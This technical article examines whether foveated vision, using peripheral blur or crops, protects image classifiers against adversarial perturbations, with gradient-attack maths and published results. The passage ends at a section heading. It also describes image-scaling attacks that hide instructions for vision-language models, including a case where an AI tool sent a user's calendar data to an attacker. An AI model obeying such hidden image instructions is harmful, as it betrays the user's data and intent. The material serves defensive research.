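# Foveated vision with a blurred periphery as a defence against adversarial perturbations

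## Adversarial perturbations, the eye's uneven sampling, and the proposed defence

Foveated vision, such as human vision, is sharp around the point of gaze and coarser further out. Most computer vision models instead process the whole image at one resolution. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a model give a wrong answer. It can fool an image classifier, a program that assigns a label such as "cat" to a picture, even when a person would hardly notice the change. People seem largely unaffected by such perturbations, and since 2015 some researchers have asked whether a model that samples images as the eye does would be harder to fool. They hope that much of the perturbation will fall outside the region the model samples closely, where blur or sparse sampling removes the fine detail on which the perturbation depends.

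### How an attacker finds a perturbation

Anyone who has a classifier's parameters can compute its gradient with respect to the image, which measures how much the model's score for a label rises or falls when a given pixel gets slightly brighter. Developers use gradients to adjust a model's parameters during training, but an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the image.

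An invented classifier takes images of four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The first two pixels show an object and the last two show background. The classifier computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 4x₄ and labels the image "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The image (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5) scores 0.3, so its label is "cat". The gradient of the score is the list of weights (2, −1, 3, −4), so an attacker can lower the score by darkening pixels 1 and 3 and brightening pixels 2 and 4. Changing every pixel by ε in this way lowers the score by 10ε. With ε = 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, the score drops by 0.31 and the label changes to "dog". A real classifier's input often measures 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers. The effects of small changes to all these numbers can add up, so a much smaller change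 per pixel may be enough.

The limit on the change is the attacker's budget, ε. Most experiments cap the change to each pixel separately (the ℓ∞ norm) and write the cap as a fraction such as 4/255. Others cap the total length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes (the ℓ2 norm), so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot and leave the rest untouched. In an adversarial patch attack, the attacker may change one small, visible region by any amount but must leave the rest of the image alone.

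Real networks are not linear, and their gradient changes as the image changes. Attackers therefore take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each. The standard procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD), whose update for a per-pixel budget is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

Here x_t is the image after t steps, y is the correct label, and L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel moves by the step size α. The projection Π_ε then limits each pixel's total change to ε and keeps its brightness within the legal range. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient, rescaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation if its length exceeds the budget. Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on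 Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, used 25 steps of Auto-PGD, a variant that adjusts its own step size, and found that further steps lowered accuracy only slightly.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's full details, including its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and tries it on another, without using the second model's details. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account and optimises the perturbation through it.

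To see how this difference affects foveation, suppose a defender of the four-pixel classifier blurs the background by replacing pixels 3 and 4 with their average. The clean image still scores 0.3 because its background was already even. The old perturbation darkened one background pixel and brightened the other by the same amount, so averaging cancels that part exactly. An attacker who keeps using the undefended model's gradient now needs a budget of 26/255 to flip the label, up from 8/255. But an attacker who includes the averaging in the calculation gets a different gradient, (2, −1, −0.5, −0.5), brightens both background pixels, and succeeds at 20/255. The blur therefore helps in this example, but less than the transfer test suggests.

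Some defences lose all of their apparent gain under a better attack. Gradient masking occurs when a defence looks strong because the attack cannot get useful gradients from it, although perturbations that fool the model still exist. Random noise and operations with flat or broken gradients are common causes. Shah and Raj's image transform, R-Blur, adds random noise before it blurs, and they report taking several precautions against mistaking gradient masking for robustness.

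Any new defence also has to compete with adversarial training, which trains the model on perturbed images. Shah and Raj describe it as highly effective against the kinds of perturbation used in training but often much less effective against other kinds. This is one reason they look to biology, since a defence modelled on the eye need not be designed for a particular kind of perturbation.

### What the eye keeps and what it discards

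Eccentricity is the distance from the fixation point, where the eye is looking, measured in degrees of visual angle. A thumbnail at arm's length spans about one degree. The retina has two kinds of light-sensitive cell: cones, for colour and daylight vision, and rods, for vision in dim light. Cones crowd into the fovea, a small pit at the centre of the retina, and their density falls steeply away from its centre. Ameln, Witten and colleagues (2025) imaged both eyes of 30 healthy people for *In Vivo Cone Photoreceptor Topography of the Human Foveola* and found an average of about 175,500 cones per square millimetre at the centre. Density fell to half of that only 151 micrometres away, or roughly half a degree. *Human photoreceptor topography* (1990), an older study of eight donated retinas, reported a higher average peak of 199,000, with individuals ranging from 100,000 to 324,000, and a tenfold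 drop within one millimetre (about 3.5°). Ameln and colleagues suspect that shrinkage of the dead tissue explains the most extreme of the older values.

Acuity falls too, and a simple linear formula describes the fall well over the central part of the visual field:

$$S(E) = S_0\,(1 + E/E_2)$$

S(E) is the smallest angle a person can resolve at eccentricity E, S₀ is the smallest angle at the centre of gaze, and E₂ is the eccentricity at which S(E) is twice S₀. For standard 20/20 vision, S₀ is about one arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree. E₂ depends heavily on the task, and *Peripheral vision and pattern recognition* (Strasburger, Rentschler and Jüttner, 2011) collects values for different tasks. The last column of the table below applies the formula to these values.

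| Task | Typical E₂ | Threshold at 10°, relative to the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether two lines are aligned | 0.7° | 15 times |
| Finding the gap in a ring | 1.0° | 11 times |
| Reading single letters | 2.3° | 5 times |
| Resolving stripes | 2.6° | 5 times |

These figures are rough; for the gap-in-a-ring task alone, published values run from 1.0° to 2.6°. The threshold rises linearly with eccentricity, so it doubles at E₂ and triples at twice E₂. E₂ is often misread as a distance over which the threshold keeps doubling. In *Seven Myths on Crowding and Peripheral Vision*, Strasburger (2020) calculates from S₀ = 1 arcminute and E₂ = 1° that the smallest resolvable gap grows by only 0.017° for each degree of eccentricity. He calls the loss of resolution "rather modest" and blames textbook illustrations for exaggerating it.

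A recent measurement supports this. In *Resolution limit of the eye*, Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025) slid a display towards and away from 18 observers to find the finest black-and-white pattern they could detect. The limit was 94 pixels per degree at the centre of vision and 2.3 times lower 10° away. The linear formula then gives an E₂ of nearly 8°, well above any value in the table. However, the tasks differ, and detecting a high-contrast pattern should be easier than saying where a gap is.

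The choice between such figures affects how much blur a "human-like" model should apply. A 224-pixel-wide image that fills 20° of a person's view supplies about 11 pixels per degree. If the person looks at its centre, its left and right edges are 10° out. The detection limit of Ashraf and colleagues is still about 41 pixels per degree there, so the eye would lose none of the image's detail. The gap-in-a-ring values give a limit of 5.5 pixels per degree at the same place, so the eye would lose half the resolution. The model's builder therefore has to choose a viewing distance and a task before using biological data to decide how strongly to blur the image.

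Contrast, the difference between a pattern's light and dark parts, also matters because most adversarial perturbations have very little of it. Sensitivity to contrast declines with eccentricity. According to *Color needs luminance for visual selection during scene search*, the decline is very steep for fine patterns and much shallower for coarse ones. *castleCSF*, a model of contrast sensitivity fitted to earlier measurements, gives the same result for black-and-white patterns. Faint, fine patterns are therefore the first to become invisible in the periphery (everything outside the closely sampled region), while faint, coarse ones remain visible further out.

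Colour resolution drops faster than black-and-white resolution away from the centre of gaze. In the experiment by Ashraf and colleagues, the limit fell by a factor of 4.9 for red-green patterns and 4.8 for yellow-violet patterns between the centre and 10°. The periphery loses fine colour detail, but it still sees colour. Tyler (2015), in *Peripheral Color Demo*, used coloured disks that grow with eccentricity to show that peripheral colours can look vivid, contrary to a belief he found widespread even among vision scientists. R-Blur desaturates the periphery as well as blurring it. The desaturation may be a useful defence, but it seems a cruder loss of colour than the eye's, judging by Tyler's demonstration.

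Cone spacing explains only part of all this. *Visual acuity and stereopsis across the parafoveal and perifoveal retina* puts the growth in the smallest readable symbol between 2.5° and 15° at about eightfold, while cone density over the same range only halves. Later stages of the visual system compress the periphery further. In the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, a degree of the visual field near the fixation point takes up far more tissue than a degree further out. Cortical magnification is the number of millimetres of cortex per degree. Himmelberg, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking the V1 map*, measured it in 40 people with brain imaging and fitted

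$$M(E) = \frac{17.9}{E + 1.2}$$

This is the reciprocal of the linear acuity formula, with an E₂ of 1.2°. It gives 5.6 mm of cortex per degree at 2° and 1.8 mm at 9°, so a patch of the scene at 2° gets about ten times the cortical area of an equal patch at 9°. This allocation affects what people see. In *Cortical magnification eliminates differences in contrast sensitivity*, enlarging patterns to compensate for the smaller cortical area removed the difference in contrast sensitivity between 2° and 6°.

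Blur is a fair first approximation to peripheral vision. The Anstis Lab's *Peripheral Acuity* page shows two pictures of the San Diego skyline, one blurred progressively towards its edges. The two look equally sharp when the viewer looks steadily at the centre of each. But blur leaves out crowding, in which an object in the periphery, even one large enough to resolve, becomes unrecognisable because other shapes are closer to it than about half its distance from the centre of gaze.

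People make up for a small fovea with saccades, quick jumps of the eye to a new fixation point. In *Similarities and Differences Between Eye and Mouse Dynamics During Web Pages Exploration*, viewers fixated on each point for 236 milliseconds on average, then jumped about 6°. *How central and peripheral vision influence focal and ambient processing* reports a mean fixation of 292 milliseconds for photographs of scenes. The eye therefore takes three or four sharp samples a second, each of a small part of the scene, and coarse peripheral vision has to help guide the next saccade.

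### The defence as three claims

In a model, foveation means any processing that keeps detail near a fixation point and reduces or discards it elsewhere. The attended region is the area the model samples at full or nearly full resolution. Foveation can work as a filter against adversarial perturbations only if three conditions hold.

1. The harmful part of the perturbation lies in the periphery.
2. Blur or sparse sampling removes it there.
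3. The fixation point lands on the object.

The first claim depends partly on the size of the attended region and on the type of perturbation budget. According to Shah and Raj, less than 1 per cent of the human visual field gets high-fidelity sampling, but a model that has to recognise an object from a few glances needs a much larger attended region. If a linear score has equally large weights everywhere, and a defence deletes everything outside an attended region covering a quarter of the image, an attacker with a per-pixel budget keeps a quarter of the original effect, because each surviving pixel can still move only by ε. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation in the attended region and keep half the effect, the square root of a quarter. The same foveation can therefore look much stronger under a per-pixel budget than under an ℓ2 budget. If a network relies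 mostly on the attended object, the weights are larger there and the attacker keeps more of the effect under both budgets.

The second claim is about the texture of the perturbation. In the four-pixel example, the background changes alternated in sign, so averaging cancelled them. An attacker who knew about the averaging switched to a change that did not alternate. Real perturbations may contain both kinds of pattern. Testing this claim requires letting the attacker adapt to the blur, then measuring what remains of the perturbation after blurring.

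The third claim concerns the mechanism that chooses the fixation point, which designers have to build. If the fixation point lands on the background, foveation blurs the object and keeps the perturbation beside it sharp, which is worse than no foveation. Using several fixation points makes missing the object less likely, but it also partly weakens the first claim, because more of the image enters the attended region at some point and less of it stays in the periphery.

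Shah and Raj propose a somewhat different mechanism. They hypothesise that constant exposure to scenes at several levels of fidelity makes human vision insensitive to the textures and fine patterns that attacks exploit, and that training on foveated images could do the same for a network. If they are right, some robustness should remain even inside the attended region, where a filter removes little or nothing. This is a reason to test the two mechanisms separately, since a model trained on foveated images may resist attack because of what it has learnt, with little contribution from the filter.

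### Four attackers

Research on robustness usually assumes an attacker who can change the whole image, as Shah and Raj did. This attacker is hard to defend against because it can perturb object and background together. But a single accuracy figure against it cannot show which of the three claims held. A model could resist the attack because blur removed the peripheral part of the perturbation, or because training had made the model less sensitive to perturbations across the whole image.

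Foveation is most likely to work against an attacker who must leave the attended region untouched and can only spread a faint perturbation over the periphery or place an adversarial patch there. A defence that stops this attacker directly supports the second claim. If it fails, the periphery still carries enough signal to change the model's answer after blurring or subsampling.

Some attackers perturb only the attended region. Blurring the periphery gives almost no protection against these attacks, because the model keeps that region sharp by design. Any protection has to come from training or from the smaller number of pixels that the attacker can usefully change. An attacker who knows how the model chooses its fixation points can work out in advance where to put the perturbation, while one who does not may have to spread it over every plausible fixation point.

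The last attacker tries to move the fixation point. Many foveated models use a second network to choose fixation points. R-Blur uses a version of DeepGaze-III, which predicts where people would look in a picture. The second network also has gradients, which an attacker can use to find a perturbation that moves the fixation point onto a patch or away from the object. Such a perturbation defeats the third claim without having to fool the classifier on a well-centred view.

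Each of these attackers can have full knowledge of the model, know only an undefended model, or optimise the attack through the foveation itself. The same model may give widely different results under a background-only transfer attack and an adaptive attack on the whole image, and both results can be correct.

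## What peripheral blur removes from a perturbation

How much of a perturbation peripheral blur removes depends mainly on how coarse the perturbation's pattern is. A short calculation gives the amounts and shows why the blur doesn't guarantee robustness.

### Waves, noise and constant shifts

For a given fixation point, each pixel of the blurred image is a weighted average of pixels in the original. Blurring is therefore a linear map, T, and

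$$T(x+\delta) = Tx + T\delta$$

where x is the clean image and δ is the perturbation. The model receives the blurred clean image plus the blurred perturbation, so we can work out Tδ without knowing what the picture shows. The equation stops holding if the perturbation moves the fixation point, because T then changes too.

A Gaussian blur of width σ gives a pixel at distance r a weight proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²), with the weights scaled to add up to 1. Suppose the perturbation is a wave that gets brighter and darker once every P pixels. Each average mixes crests with troughs. Because the weights are symmetric, the result is a wave of the same period in the same place, with its amplitude multiplied by

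$$\exp(-2\pi^2\sigma^2/P^2)$$

If the noise is instead independent from pixel to pixel, blurring multiplies its variance by the sum of the squared blur weights. For a two-dimensional Gaussian that sum is 1/(4πσ²), so the typical size of the noise is multiplied by the square root of this, or about 0.28/σ.

If each pixel moves up or down at random by the full perturbation budget of 8/255, a Gaussian blur with σ = 3 pixels reduces the typical change to 0.75/255. The same blur almost eliminates a wave with a period of 4 pixels, while a wave with a period of 32 pixels keeps 84 per cent of its amplitude. Blurring does not affect a constant shift that brightens every pixel by 8/255, because the average of equal values is the same value.

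R-Blur's blur is strongest at the far edge of the image, where it has a width of 10.9 pixels and reduces random noise of ±8/255 to about 0.2/255. The table compares the two widths.

| Period of the wave (pixels) | Cycles across a 224-pixel image | Amplitude kept at σ = 3 | Amplitude kept at σ = 10.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56 | 0.0015% | practically 0 |
| 8 | 28 | 6% | practically 0 |
| 16 | 14 | 50% | 0.01% |
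| 32 | 7 | 84% | 10% |
| 64 | 3.5 | 96% | 56% |
| 224 | 1 | 99.6% | 95% |
| Constant shift | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The blur halves the amplitude of a wave whose period is about 5.3σ. That period is 16 pixels for the weaker blur and 58 pixels, roughly a quarter of the image's width, for the stronger. In a foveated image σ grows with eccentricity, so the same wave may remain near the attended region but disappear at the edge of the image.

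These figures assume a small per-pixel budget. An adversarial patch can use the whole brightness range, so a wave inside it can have an amplitude of 127/255. If the wave has a period of 8 pixels, a blur of σ = 3 pixels removes 94 per cent of its amplitude and leaves about 8/255. Many experiments allow an attacker to add no more than that to an unblurred image.

### What an attacker confined to the periphery can still gain

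The weights in a blur are never negative and add up to 1, so averaging with them cannot increase the largest pixel change. It doesn't always reduce that change either, since it leaves the constant shift unchanged. A defender who knows only that the perturbation is within ε before the blur can therefore conclude only that it is within ε afterwards.

The gradient gives a more useful estimate of the danger. Let g be the gradient of the model's loss at the blurred input. To first order, a perturbation δ raises the loss by g·Tδ, which equals (T′g)·δ, where T′ is the transpose of T. T′g is the gradient with respect to the original, unblurred image. It is what a white-box attack computes when it runs through the blur. If the attacker may change only the pixels in the periphery, S, each by at most ε, the best choice is to push every one of them by ε in the direction of its entry in T′g. The loss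 then rises by

$$\varepsilon \sum_{i \in S} \left| (T'g)_i \right|$$

This is ε times the ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute values) of T′g on S. It can't exceed ε times the ℓ1 norm of g over the whole image, and how close it comes to that bound depends on the texture of g. T′ averages away neighbouring entries of g that mostly alternate in sign, but the attacker loses almost nothing if g has the same sign over areas much wider than σ.

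Blur helps the defender most when the gradient varies independently from pixel to pixel. With σ = 3, an attacker who ignores the blur and follows the sign of g keeps about 1.8 per cent of the gain available without the blur, while one who accounts for it by following the sign of T′g keeps 9.4 per cent, five times as much. At σ = 10.9 the figures are 0.13 and 2.6 per cent, a nineteenfold difference. A test with an unadapted attack therefore overstates the strength of the defence more as the blur gets stronger.

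Real gradients are probably less favourable than this. A network trained on blurred images has to classify from coarse patterns, so its gradient should also be coarse. It can also become more sensitive to faint differences, which makes g larger. In a control experiment by Shah and Raj, a network with a uniform blur of σ = 10.5 fell to 1 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, at a budget of only 0.004 (about 1/255). That result would be hard to explain if blur alone removed 97 per cent of the attack's effect.

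### Hiding detail and destroying it

A computer can restore a wave that has shrunk to a thousandth of its amplitude, too faint for a person to see, by multiplying it by a thousand. The Gaussian's factor gets very small for short periods but never reaches zero, so in exact arithmetic, dividing each wave by its factor would recover the original image, including the perturbation.

Computers round numbers, which in practice limits how weak a wave can become and still survive the blur. Neural networks commonly store values with 32 bits, which gives steps of about 0.00000006 for a pixel between 0.5 and 1. After a blur of σ = 3, a wave of period 4 that started at 8/255 still measures about eight of these steps, while a wave of period 2 falls far below one step and is lost. (Software usually cuts the Gaussian off at a few widths, which alters the smallest attenuation factors but hardly affects the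 larger ones.) Rounding the blurred image to the 255 brightness steps of an ordinary file removes much more. The period-4 wave then measures about a ten-thousandth of a step, and a wave of period 8 measures about half a step.

A blur without rounding, noise or downsampling does not guarantee that the model cannot recover the detail. A network will not necessarily learn to undo the blur, because sharpening amplifies any noise present and early layers with small filters may be bad at it. But an attack needs much less than a full reconstruction, since it only has to change the model's score.

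Noise can permanently mask faint waves, and it masks them better when a defence adds it after the blur, because the blur has then shrunk the perturbation but not the noise. R-Blur adds noise first. Wherever its blur is roughly uniform, it scales the noise and the perturbation by the same factor at each period, so the blur does not make the noise any better at masking the perturbation. The noise may still help a great deal, and in Shah and Raj's tests it contributed more than any other component of R-Blur.

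Downsampling after a blur destroys detail. If a model keeps every fourth pixel in each direction, the smaller image cannot represent waves with periods shorter than 8 original pixels. Whatever the blur leaves of these waves appears as coarser waves, an effect called aliasing, and mixes with the genuine coarse content. A strong enough blur leaves too little of them to do harm.

### Sampling without smoothing

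If a model subsamples the periphery without blurring it first, an attacker can exploit aliasing. Suppose the model keeps every fourth pixel of the wave of period 4 that a blur of σ = 3 almost erased. If the samples fall on the crests, all of them are brighter by the full 8/255, so the fine wave becomes a constant shift. This matters for foveated models that save computation by reading only a few peripheral pixels.

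How much smoothing helps depends on how the attacker's perturbation is limited. An image can be shrunk by a factor of k in each direction by copying one pixel from each k × k block or by averaging the block. If each pixel can change by at most ε, the worst case is the same for both methods, because an attacker can shift every pixel in a block by ε and so move the average by ε. If the perturbation's ℓ2 norm is limited instead, averaging cuts the attacker's largest first-order gain by a factor of k relative to copying. Averaging helps most against an attacker who makes large changes to a few pixels, because it divides each pixel's effect on the block's value by k², whereas copying passes on any change to the copied pixel in full.

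Image-scaling attacks exploit this weakness on a larger scale by hiding a second picture in the pixels that a resizing program reads. A person might see a cat in the full-size image while the model receives a small image of a dog. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) introduced the attack and used it to cause obvious misclassifications by image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent. The attack worked even though the attackers did not know which scaling method the services used.

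*Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) explains why an attacker can control a downscaled image by changing only a few pixels of the original. A scaling program moves a window across the image in steps and computes one output pixel at each position. If the window is w pixels wide and each step is β pixels long, at most a fraction (w/β)² of the image's pixels affects the result. The TensorFlow library used fixed windows of 1, 2 and 4 pixels for its nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic methods. When it shrinks an image eightfold in each dimension, an attacker therefore needs to control at most 1.6, 6 or 25 per cent of the pixels, respectively. The Pillow library widened its windows in proportion to the step for every method except nearest-neighbour.

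Quiring and colleagues then attacked 600 ImageNet photographs. The shrunken image fooled the classifier in nearly every case, whichever library did the scaling; the lowest success rate was 87 per cent, for Pillow's bilinear method. In a study with 36 participants, most attack images went undetected with the TensorFlow and OpenCV libraries once the scaling factor exceeded 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, participants always spotted the hidden picture, because smoothing over wide windows had forced the attacker to change so many pixels. Quiring and colleagues also proposed rebuilding the vulnerable pixels from their neighbours before scaling, but *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) described ways to attack through such defences.

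Deployed AI systems still have this problem. In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits published *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, which demonstrated it on Google's Gemini command-line tool, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant and Genspark, among others. The company hid a written instruction in an image by slightly brightening chosen pixels in a dark area. Bicubic scaling then turned the background red and revealed the instruction in black letters. In the command-line demonstration, the instruction made the tool send the user's calendar data to the attacker. The tool's configuration allowed such actions without confirmation, so scaling was only part of the failure. Trail of Bits advises developers to avoid downscaling, or at least to show users the image that the model receives.

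In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) report success rates of 87 to 91 per cent for a scaling attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash that adapts to the model's replies. The evidence is thin, because they used only 20 images and their abstract gives a different figure, 84.5 per cent. Success also hardly varied between scaling methods, which is odd because the attack should depend on exactly which pixels each method uses.

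Smoothing does little to remove a message that is already coarse. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, generated pictures of textures such as foliage and woven cloth, with broad light and dark areas that spell out an instruction. They tested four commercial vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. An attack counted as successful if the model missed the instruction at 512 × 512 pixels but reported it after downscaling. The average success rate was 58.75 per cent at 64 × 64 pixels, 17.68 per cent at 128 × 128 and 6.85 per cent at 224 × 224. In a separate test on 100 images with an open model, the success rate was 67 per cent with a Gaussian blur of σ = 1 and 68 per cent without it. The table's formula predicts such a small effect, because shrinking 512 pixels to 64 already removes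 waves with periods below 16 pixels, and a blur of σ = 1 preserves 93 per cent of the amplitude of a wave with a 16-pixel period.

Downscaling revealed the coarse message by removing the fine texture that had masked it. Peripheral blur could likewise reveal a pattern that the model would overlook in a sharp image, a risk that the filter idea leaves out. However, the effect was weak except under severe downscaling, so it would probably matter only where the periphery is very coarse.

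### Which frequencies perturbations use

Blur removes fine patterns and spares coarse ones, so how well it defends against an attack depends on which kind the attacker uses. Researchers usually describe how fine a pattern is by its spatial frequency, the number of cycles across the image. Finer patterns have higher frequencies. A Fourier transform splits any perturbation into waves of different spatial frequencies.

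Early results were mixed. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found ordinarily trained models more sensitive to high-frequency perturbations, which favours blur. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) restricted attacks to chosen frequency bands. Low-frequency attacks had a significant advantage over unrestricted ones only against defended models, and the leading ImageNet defences in the test were roughly as vulnerable to them as undefended models were. Those defences had apparently relied on perturbations being fine-grained, as peripheral blur does.

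Newer measurements confirm that ordinary attacks put most of their energy into fine patterns. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, found that PGD perturbations of 4/255 against ImageNet networks had little power at the lowest frequencies and more towards the highest. Other budgets and attack methods gave very similar profiles. Part of this rise comes from adding together the power of all the waves at each frequency. There are many more distinct waves at high frequencies, so white noise would also show a rising curve. If every wave up to 112 cycles per image had equal power, three-quarters of the total would lie between 56 and 112 cycles, where periods are 2 to 4 pixels. A blur of σ = 3 still helps the defender because it removes practically everything in that band, but the curve doesn't show that any single fine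 wave matters more to the network than a coarse one.

In *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared perturbed images with the clean originals and found that the damage tends to rise with frequency. The perturbations hardly changed the amplitudes of low-frequency waves, but they affected the phase, or position, of waves at all frequencies, including the low ones that a blur would keep.

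The frequencies that perturbations use also depend on the model and its training data. When Shao and colleagues trained networks to rely more on low frequencies, by scrambling the other frequencies in 30 or 50 per cent of the training images, the attacks shifted towards low frequencies too. The networks became only modestly more robust, and training on filtered images instead brought no gain. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that perturbations against a standard ImageNet model use high frequencies less than those against a standard model for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-pixel images. A blur chosen to remove perturbations made for one undefended network may therefore work badly for another, and adding the blur itself changes the network being attacked.

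Restricting an attack to coarse patterns barely lowers its success rate. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) attacked Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, on 400 multiple-choice questions about images with a budget of 8/255. Unrestricted PGD succeeded 81 per cent of the time, low-frequency PGD 79 per cent and high-frequency PGD 82 per cent. These rates partly reflect a fragile model, since random noise alone changed about half of its answers in a related test. The attacks also covered the whole image and did not have to pass through a blur. Even so, the similar rates suggest that a defence that removes only one frequency band may not help much.

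Low-frequency perturbations can also transfer between models, which helps an attacker who lacks the defended model's gradients. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches for perturbations in the compressed code of an image generator, whose decoder turns them into smooth, coarse changes. These perturbations transfer strongly across different kinds of model, and their energy is concentrated near zero frequency. *Frame the adversary* (2026) replaces the usual choice between high and low bands with a more flexible method for finding the frequencies that are effective against a given model.

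People notice coarse perturbations more easily than fine ones. For this reason, *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) limited its attack to middle and high frequencies. Peripheral blur is thus more useful against an attacker who must keep the image looking untouched than against one who only has to respect a numerical limit on the size of the perturbation. Both attackers can still use middle frequencies, since a blur with σ = 3 only halves the amplitude of a wave of period 16.

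## Cropping the image to the attended object

Cropping removes the periphery entirely, whereas blurring lets an attacker's coarse patterns through. The model cuts out a rectangle around the fixation point, resizes it to fit the classifier's input and discards the rest of the image. If the rectangle is in the right place, a perturbation outside it, even an adversarial patch, has no effect on the classifier, however coarse or bright it is. But the perturbation may influence where the rectangle goes. Cropping also removes any clues in the object's surroundings and leaves perturbations inside the rectangle in place.

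### Why a crop might weaken the perturbation it keeps

*Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (Luo, Boix and colleagues, 2015) argued that cropping also weakens the part of the perturbation on the object itself. Luo and colleagues started from an existing explanation of adversarial perturbations, that image classifiers behave almost linearly. If a network's score f were fully linear, adding a perturbation δ would change it by the same amount on any image x, and f(x + δ) − f(x) would equal f(δ). They computed both quantities for networks trained on ImageNet and found them unrelated. But when they scaled a perturbation up from zero, the score of the correct label at first changed roughly linearly.

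This led to their first hypothesis: a network responds linearly to small changes in regions that contain an object it recognises, and may respond non-linearly elsewhere. They point to the network's rectified linear units, which pass on positive inputs as they are and output zero for negative ones. An object activates many of these units, so small changes to it pass through them unchanged. The hypothesis does not specify how the network responds to changes where it recognises no object, which matters for attacks on the background.

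The second hypothesis concerns the crop, T, which is a linear map like the blur. If the network is locally linear with weights w, its score for the cropped image is

$$w \cdot T(x+\delta) = w \cdot Tx + w \cdot T\delta$$

Objects appear in ImageNet at many sizes and positions, so the network has learnt to recognise them after a shift or a change of scale, and cropping changes the first term little. The network has had no similar training on perturbations. Luo and colleagues therefore expected the second term to shrink, because cropping moves and rescales a pattern that worked only in its original place and size.

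How well cropping protects the model depends on whether the attacker accounts for the crop. Suppose the crop is half as wide and half as high as the image, the model enlarges it to full size by copying each pixel into a 2 × 2 block, and the gradient for this enlarged view varies independently from pixel to pixel. A perturbation computed for the whole image is then no better than random noise, and its expected first-order gain is zero. An attacker who computes the gradient through the crop has to change all four pixels in a block together, and gets half the gain of one who can change each pixel separately. If the gradient instead has the same sign throughout each block, this attacker gets the full gain.

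### The masking test

Luo and colleagues used the hand-drawn boxes that mark objects in ImageNet to test which part of a perturbation reduces accuracy. They computed a perturbation for the whole image, then kept only the part inside the box or only the part outside it. They measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses.

For AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, the part of the perturbation on the object did nearly as much damage as the whole perturbation. Accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher with only the background part than with only the object part. This counts against the idea of foveation as a filter, whose first claim is that the harmful part lies in the periphery. Cropping to the object keeps the part that did nearly all the damage, so if the crop restores accuracy, most of the improvement should come from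 the change of position and scale.

The test provides less evidence about how dangerous the background is. Luo and colleagues optimised each perturbation over the whole image before masking it, and the attack they used, BFGS, tends to concentrate its changes on the object. An attacker confined to the background from the start would have looked for a different pattern. They raised the possibility that such patterns exist, but their follow-up experiment measured linearity using the same whole-image perturbations, and they did not run an attack built for the background.

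### How much accuracy the crops restored

In their main experiment, Luo and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that pushed the correct label out of the top five, then cropped the perturbed image in two ways. The object crop used the hand-drawn box, which amounts to a perfect choice of fixation point. For the saliency crops, they used a model that predicts where people look to select three regions, and averaged the classifier's scores over them. The attack was not designed to mislead that model. The table gives top-5 accuracy under the BFGS attack.

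| Network | Clean image | Perturbed image | Perturbed, object crop | Perturbed, saliency crops | Clean, object crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.4% | 0.5% | 78.0% | 70.8% | 81.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 87.4% | 1.0% | 83.1% | 78.8% | 89.4% |
| VGG | 85.4% | 0.6% | 82.6% | 81.6% | 91.2% |

Cropping away clutter helps even with an image that hasn't been attacked, so the last column is a fairer baseline than the first. AlexNet's recovery from 0.5 to 78.0 per cent still leaves it 4 points below that baseline, and VGG is nearly 9 points below. Under a second attack, which follows the sign of the gradient, VGG's object crop reached only 68.6 per cent, about 23 points below the clean crop.

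Searching for the smallest perturbation also favours the defence. It produces images that the network only just gets wrong, so weakening the perturbation even slightly can restore the right answer. Luo and colleagues also tested BFGS perturbations of a fixed size, an average change of 5.3 brightness steps per pixel. AlexNet then scored 11.7 per cent on the whole image and 54.0 per cent on the object crop, a gain of 42 points, compared with 78 for the smallest perturbations. They also estimate how much larger a perturbation must be to fool the network after a crop, but their figures conflict. The main text gives about 5 times for BFGS, while the appendix gives factors from 8 to 26.

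They also computed a perturbation for the object crop itself. It cut AlexNet's accuracy on the crop from 81.9 to 1.75 per cent, so a crop that the attacker knows in advance offers little protection. Accuracy returned to 76.8 per cent when they shifted the crop to take in a little background, and to 75.1 per cent when they pasted the perturbed object back into the full image. With perturbations of the fixed size of 5.3, the same two changes restored accuracy to only 33.0 and 51.0 per cent.

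Luo and colleagues concluded that a defender can always switch to a foveation the attacker did not plan for. The defence therefore depends on secrecy or chance. It would fail against a perturbation that works for many crops at once, but they did not try to build such a perturbation.

### Attacking a model that chooses its own crops

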